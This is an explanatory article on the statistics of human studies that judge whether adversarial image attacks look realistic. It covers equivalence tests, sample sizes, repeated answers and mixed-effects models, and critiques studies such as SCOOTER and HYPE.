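| Viewers | 50, online | 30, online | At least 15 for most methods |
| Entry test | Colour vision and practice pairs | 65% correct on real and on generated pictures | Sharpness of sight and colour vision |
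| Answer | Five-point scale | Real or fake | Depends on the method |
| Length | About 18 minutes | About 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes a session |
| Room and screen | The viewer's own | The viewer's own | Controlled |
| Pay | Fixed | 2 cents for each correct answer | Not part of the rules |

HYPE's score is the percentage of all pictures that people misjudge. Let $F$ be the share of fake pictures that they call real and $R$ the share of real pictures that they call fake. With equal numbers of each, the score is

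$$\frac{F + R}{2}$$

For realistic fakes, $F = 1 - R$, so the score is exactly 50%. For the best set of small faces, people judged 62.2% of the fakes and 60.7% of the real faces to be real, and the score was 50.7%.

HYPE's entry test selects for the skill that the study measures. Viewers must judge at least 65% of the real pictures and 65% of the fakes correctly to take part, which excludes people who are bad at spotting fakes. This makes it harder for a generator to fool the viewers, but the error rate no longer describes people in general. SCOOTER's practice pairs have a similar but weaker effect, because the edits in them are easier to see. ITU's entry tests check only the viewer's eyesight.

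Fazlija and colleagues criticise HYPE for not screening viewers appropriately. For example, it has no colour-vision test, which matters for attacks that recolour photographs. However, it pays viewers for each correct answer, which, unlike a fixed fee, gives them a reason to keep looking carefully.

The main advantage of a laboratory is control over the screen, the light and the viewing distance. Online studies give up that control to reach a larger and more varied group of people at a lower cost. ITU notes that results also differ systematically between laboratories, possibly because their viewers differ in skill.

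### Viewers who are looking for edits

The main objection to these studies is that their viewers expect modified images, so they are far more alert than someone scrolling through holiday photographs. SCOOTER's advertisement reads, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" Participants then study examples of edits, and a leaderboard rewards those who judge the most pictures correctly. Fazlija and colleagues say that their advertisement avoids priming people, but this is true only in that it doesn't describe a particular attack.

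Using viewers who are looking for edits makes the test strict. If they can't tell altered images from real ones, people who aren't looking will probably do no better. If they can, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have caught changes that almost everyone else would miss. It doesn't show whether the attack would fool ordinary people.

However, suspicious viewers also doubt real pictures, which can help the attack by narrowing the gap between its images and real ones. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people called 5.9% of the real faces fake when the generated ones were poor, but 39.3% when the generated ones were good. Showing viewers examples can also misdirect their attention, so that someone who has just learned to look for odd colours and sharp edges may overlook a chair with five legs.

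The test is also not strict enough for every purpose. A viewer who spends six seconds on each of 106 pictures is more alert than a casual observer, but probably less thorough than an investigator who can spend an afternoon on one suspicious file.

Researchers can measure how unsuspecting people react by giving them another task, such as writing captions, and asking afterwards whether anything looked wrong. Each person can do this only once, because the question makes them suspicious. SCOOTER's first experiment collected 3,700 ratings of altered images from 74 people, but collecting that many unsuspecting answers would take 3,700 people.

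A cheaper option is to vary the instructions within one study. Half of the viewers, chosen at random, could receive the usual warning that photographs may have been edited, while the other half receive no warning. Both groups would rate how natural each photograph looks, using the same scale and pictures from the same collection. The difference between the groups would show how much the warning affects ratings for the attack being tested, though the unwarned group may also grow suspicious after a few strange pictures.

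### What to report

Authors should report where they found the viewers, what connection the viewers had to the research team, and what expertise they had. ITU also asks for details such as age, gender and occupation, because panels with different skills can give different results. In SCOOTER's experiments, the viewers' median age was 29 and South Africans were overrepresented, so the results may not hold for older people or for other countries.

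The paper or its appendix should reproduce everything the viewers read, including the advertisement, the examples, the exact question and all the answer options. A summary such as "participants judged whether the images were real" would leave out the leaderboard in SCOOTER and the alternative labels in the Bristol experiments. Readers also need to know what viewers learned about the share of altered images, whether they received feedback after each answer, and whether correct answers earned them more money. The paper should also report how the images were selected, their size on screen, their file format and the viewing time.

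Authors should set the rules for excluding people before they see any answers, then report how many people each rule removed. The numbers should add up. They do for SCOOTER's first experiment, but for its last one Fazlija and colleagues list 62 losses among 90 invited people, which would leave 28 viewers, yet they analysed answers from 50.

A study should show readers whether excluding viewers changed the result. ITU requires researchers to report average scores both with and without the viewers they removed for inconsistent answers. Zhou and Firestone excluded people who quit early or whose median response time was under a second, which reduced one group from 200 to 161. They report that every pattern in their results remained statistically reliable when they included those people.

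## Deciding from the answers whether the images passed

Suppose that 20 people each see an altered photograph beside an unaltered one and choose the one that looks real. Seven choose the altered one. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time. Researchers usually call a split significant only if guessing would produce one at least as uneven less than 5% of the time, so this one is not significant. That doesn't show that people can't tell the altered photographs from real ones.

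But the study was too small to find much. If people in general chose the altered photograph only 35% of the time, a study with 20 answers would still miss the difference about three times out of four. With few enough viewers, almost no difference will be statistically significant, so an author who wants the images to pass has a reason to recruit fewer people.

### Why a missing difference proves little

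Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate the mistake with heart rates in two small groups, treating three beats per minute as the smallest difference that matters. The difference between the groups is not significant, but the data are too sparse to rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, so the result is inconclusive.

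Large studies have the opposite problem. With enough viewers, even an excellent attack would fail a test that allows no difference. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* points out that a true effect is almost never exactly zero, so a larger sample would probably have made a non-significant result significant.

Some authors compare the averages by eye instead. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that adds realistic damage to pictures of traffic signs. On a five-point scale of realism, 32 people gave real signs an average of 4.17 and the altered signs 3.66, which the paper describes as "closely matching". Two rival attacks scored 2.17 and 1.66, so the new one is clearly more realistic. But to judge whether the half-point gap between real and altered signs is close, readers need to know the largest gap that would still count as close.

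### The equivalence test

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and the data have to refute it. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would still be negligible. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then checks each end of the margin. For $N$ independent answers with average $M$ and standard deviation $SD$, compared with a fixed value $\mu$, Lakens's formulas become

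$$t_L = \frac{M - \mu + \Delta}{SD/\sqrt{N}} \qquad t_U = \frac{M - \mu - \Delta}{SD/\sqrt{N}}$$

A high $t_L$ is evidence that the true average is not below $\mu$ by as much as $\Delta$, and a low $t_U$ is evidence that it is not above $\mu$ by that much. With many answers and the usual 5% error rate, the images pass if $t_L$ is at least 1.645 and $t_U$ is at most −1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5%.)

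When viewers choose between a real and an altered image, $\mu$ is 50% and the standard deviation is about 0.5. With a margin of 5 points, a study that runs both an ordinary test and an equivalence test can end in four ways:

| Altered image chosen | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% of 2,000 | 47.7% to 51.3% | Not detectably | Yes |
| 48% of 5,000 | 46.8% to 49.2% | Yes | Yes |
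| 40% of 1,000 | 37.4% to 42.6% | Yes | No |
| 35% of 20 | 16.6% to 53.4% | Not detectably | Not shown |

The second result is a success, even though an ordinary test would find a significant difference. The last result is inconclusive.

Researchers have to fix the margin before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, if their images miss a 5-point margin, they could decide that 8 points was reasonable. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision. For an adversarial image, this could be the number of extra alarms that would make an inspector look more closely.

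An author who cares only about getting past an inspector can test just the lower end, since it doesn't matter if people choose the altered image more often than the real one. Both ends matter for a claim that people can't tell the images apart, because viewers who choose the altered image 70% of the time can see a difference, even if they prefer the wrong picture.

### How many answers it takes

To have an 80% chance of showing that viewers are within 5 points of 50%, a study needs

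$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 857$$

independent answers. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing by bad luck, for a total of 20%. Lakens's table gives 1,713 answers per group for comparing two groups with a margin of the same relative size, and comparing one group with a fixed value takes half as many as that.

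The calculation assumes that viewers choose the altered image exactly half the time. If the true figure is 48%, the study needs about 1,700 answers, because that figure is only 3 points from the edge of the margin. At 47% it needs about 3,850. If the true figure is 50%, widening the margin to 10 points reduces the number of answers needed from 857 to 215.

With 270 answers or fewer, no result can pass a 5-point margin, because the 90% interval would extend past the margin even if viewers split evenly. Many studies of adversarial images collect more answers than this, but the answers are rarely independent.

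### A study with 6,000 answers per attack

The study in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* was large enough for an equivalence test, but the researchers did not run one. For each attack, they formed 600 pairs from 200 altered images and their originals, with one altered and one unaltered picture in each pair. People saw each pair for three seconds and had to identify the realistic picture. At least ten people judged each pair, giving at least 6,000 answers per attack.

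People chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack. If the 6,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{6{,}000}} \approx 0.0065$$

The 90% interval for the colour attack would then run from 46.5% to 48.7%. People noticed some difference, because 47.6% is nearly four standard errors below 50%, but the whole interval lies within 5 points of 50%. For the texture attack, the interval runs from 42.2% to 44.4%, entirely outside that margin. The paper takes both figures as a sign that people "have a hard time distinguishing" the images, but only the colour attack meets a 5-point margin, and neither attack meets a 3-point margin.

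Each figure also comes from the best-scoring version of its attack. Other versions scored as low as 42.7% for the colour attack and 40.6% for the texture attack.

In an appendix, the paper calls the decreases at larger perturbations (to 43.7% for colour and 40.6% for texture) "not significant". If each figure came from 6,000 independent answers, the colour decrease would be more than four standard errors and the texture decrease about three, so both would be significant by the usual standard.

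The way pictures were paired may also have made the attacks seem more successful. People chose lightly altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 75% of the time, and lightly altered photocopiers 27% of the time. Such a gap would be unlikely if each picture had appeared beside its own original, so the pairs evidently mixed subjects, and many people seem to have chosen the subject they preferred. Those choices push the average towards 50% however realistic the altered pictures look. If people chose by subject half the time, an overall score of 47.6% would mean that they chose the altered picture only 45.2% of the time when judging realism.

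### When one person answers many times

That study had 598 participants. For each attack, they gave about 6,000 answers on 200 altered images, or roughly 30 per image. The study covered at least 11 versions of the attacks, so each participant must have given more than 100 answers on average.

Thirty answers about one image tell a researcher less than thirty answers about different images. If a horse has come out purple, nearly everyone will reject it, and the thirtieth rejection adds little. The same is true of a person who always picks the brighter picture. When there are $m$ answers about each image, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about the same image, $N$ answers are worth about

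$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 30$ and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 answers shrink to about 1,540:

| Attack | 90% interval, 6,000 independent answers | 90% interval, 1,540 independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (47.6%) | 46.5% to 48.7% | 45.5% to 49.7% |
| Texture (43.3%) | 42.2% to 44.4% | 41.2% to 45.4% |

The colour attack still passes, but its score is no longer significantly different from 50% at the 5% level. The texture attack's score is still clearly below 50%, though it might now lie just inside the margin. This correction covers only repeated answers about the same image. Correcting for repeated answers from the same people too would widen the intervals further, and the colour attack would stop passing if the effective number of answers fell to about 1,000.

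Ignoring these repeats can cause serious errors. In the simulations in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, tests that ignored how an effect varied between groups of related observations found nonexistent effects in about 20% to 50% of cases, instead of 5%. Ignoring repeats can also make an equivalence test too easy to pass, because an interval that is too narrow is more likely to fit inside the margin.

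Researchers often account for differences between people but not between images, a problem that *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes in psychology experiments. Their conclusions then apply only to the images they used. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that many standardised effects in brain-imaging studies shrank by half or more once the analysis allowed for variation between stimuli.

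A *mixed-effects model* handles people and images together. For person $i$ rating picture $j$, a simple version is

$$R_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{j} + u_i + w_i A_{j} + v_j + e_{ij}$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if the picture is altered and 0 if it is real. The average gap between altered and real pictures is $\beta_1$. The other terms allow for people who rate everything generously ($u_i$), people who are especially good or bad at spotting alterations ($w_i$), pictures that look more or less real than average ($v_j$) and whatever is left over ($e_{ij}$). The software estimates how much each of these varies and widens the error on $\beta_1$ accordingly. The researcher then runs the equivalence test on $\beta_1$. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial, explains that a model with both people and pictures is no harder to run than one with only people.

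A mixed model can't make up for a shortage of images. If an attack is tested on 20 photographs, adding a thousand viewers will show how people in general react to those 20, but very little about how they would react to others.

### SCOOTER's six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model and then ran an equivalence test for each of their six attacks, with a margin of 0.2 points on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The 346 people who passed the screening gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and 17,300 to altered ones.

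| Attack | Fooled the network | Average, real | Average, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded averages.) All six attacks failed. Failing an equivalence test does not prove that people can see a difference, since a study that is too small will also fail. Here, though, the gaps are large enough to show that people could see one. The smallest is more than five times the margin, and the largest covers over two-thirds of the scale. For every attack, the p-value against the upper end of the margin was 1.000 after rounding. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means that the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have succeeded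 easily.

SemAdv's images received slightly higher ratings than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap because people in its study were also more doubtful about real photographs. People spent more than eight seconds on each picture in the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with about six in the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that these attacks made people examine everything more carefully. But each study used different people, so some of the differences may come from the groups.

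### Where the 0.2 margin came from

Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin from their first three experiments. For each experiment, they drew 50 million random sets of 50 participants and calculated each set's average rating of real photographs. The averages varied most for SemAdv, from 0.75 to 1.11, or up to 0.19 from the overall average. They chose a margin of ±0.2 to allow for this variation.

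This margin reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary, not how large a gap would matter to anyone. Adding people to a study reduces the variation in averages without changing the gap that would alert an inspector. The method also makes the ratings look steadier than they are. The second and third experiments had 61 people each, and any two sets of 50 drawn from the same 61 share at least 39 people. Fresh groups of 50 would differ more. Across the six experiments, the average for real photographs ranged from 0.59 to 1.03, a difference of 0.44, which is more than twice the margin.

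The margin also came from the first three experiments, so it was fixed in advance only for the later three. The six attacks would have failed even with a margin of a full point. But a better attack with a gap of, say, 0.3 would fail only because the limit is 0.2, and that choice could reasonably be questioned.

### Did the choice of network decide the result?

The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose this network to make the test more demanding, but the same attacks might produce less obviously altered images against an ordinary network.

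In reply, Fazlija and colleagues tested the altered images on four ordinary networks and compared the number of networks each image fooled with people's ratings. The rank correlations ran from −0.16 to 0.08, so images that fooled more networks did not look much more or less real. The researchers conclude that their findings are not specific to the network they attacked.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Every image in the comparison was altered enough to fool the robust network, so the correlations can't show how the images would have looked if the attacks had needed to fool only an ordinary one. To find out, someone would have to make new images against an ordinary network and show them to people. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that new ratings for all six attacks would cost about $1,750, and that generating ACA's images alone would take about 124 hours on a graphics processor.

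A seventh study tested an attack called GA-DMI-FSA, which makes its images using other networks and looks for the smallest change that fools them. Only 108 of the 2,966 images also fooled the robust network, and 50 people rated those. The average rating was −0.52 for altered images and 0.49 for real ones, a gap of 1.01. But the images that fooled the robust network may be more heavily altered than the rest.

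The seventh study also shows how hard a 0.2 margin is to meet. Its two published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21 for the gap, which gives a 90% interval of about ±0.35, too wide to fit inside ±0.2. Even a perfect attack would have failed unless the answers had been much more consistent. The gap of 1.01 is still far too large to be due to chance, but an author who wants to pass needs more images, more people or both.

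DiffAttack's results also differ between studies. Its images averaged −1.39 in SCOOTER, between "probably modified" and "definitely modified", yet the eight viewers in *Latent Transfer Attack* judged 57% of its images to be originals. The choice of network may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different viewers and instructions.

### What an average can hide

An attack can pass an equivalence test even if a few of its images are obvious fakes. Suppose that real photographs average 0.9 on SCOOTER's scale. If 93% of the altered images also average 0.9 and the other 7% are so bad that everyone rates them −2, the gap is

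$$0.07 \times (0.9 + 2) \approx 0.2$$

which is right at the margin. An attacker who sends out 20 such images has about a 77% chance of including at least one obvious fake. Pair choices can hide even more. If people never choose 10% of the altered images and choose the rest half the time, the average is 45%, at the edge of a 5-point margin.

The results of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* show something similar for whole classes of pictures. One version of its texture attack averaged 43%. To separate the effect of the attack from people's preference for certain subjects, its scores can be set beside those of a much fainter attack on the same classes:

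| Subject | Faint attack | Texture attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merganser | 75% | 58% | −17 |
| Hyena | 67% | 53% | −14 |
| Golf cart | 48% | 35% | −13 |
| Nautilus | 44% | 43% | −1 |
| Umbrella | 39% | 40% | +1 |

The comparison suggests that the added texture made mergansers much less convincing and barely affected umbrellas, although by raw score the texture attack seems to do well on mergansers and badly on umbrellas.

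Finding individual bad images takes many ratings of each one. NCF's study collected 3,050 ratings of 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image. This is efficient for estimating an average, but a single low rating could come from a poor image or a strict viewer. If 20 people each rated the same 100 images, the 2,000 ratings would be enough to count how many images most viewers reject. Authors should report the same count for real photographs, because some of those will look fake too.

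### Success and realism together

People in SCOOTER's studies rated only images that had fooled the network, so AdvPP's ratings leave out how rarely the attack works.

Neither AdvPP nor NCF is better for every purpose. Even if nobody could spot any of AdvPP's images, it would fool both the network and people on only about 8 of every 100 photographs. NCF would match that if people missed just 9% of its successful images:

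$$0.922 \times 0.09 \approx 0.08$$

An attacker who can choose from thousands of photographs may prefer AdvPP, because its low success rate only makes the attack take longer. It would usually fail if the attacker needed to alter one particular photograph.

*Latent Transfer Attack* plots how often each attack fools other networks against how often people take its images for originals, so readers can easily see the trade-off. The paper's own attack was the stronger one against defended networks, but people took only 19% of its images for originals. Readers could not have learned this from the success rate alone.
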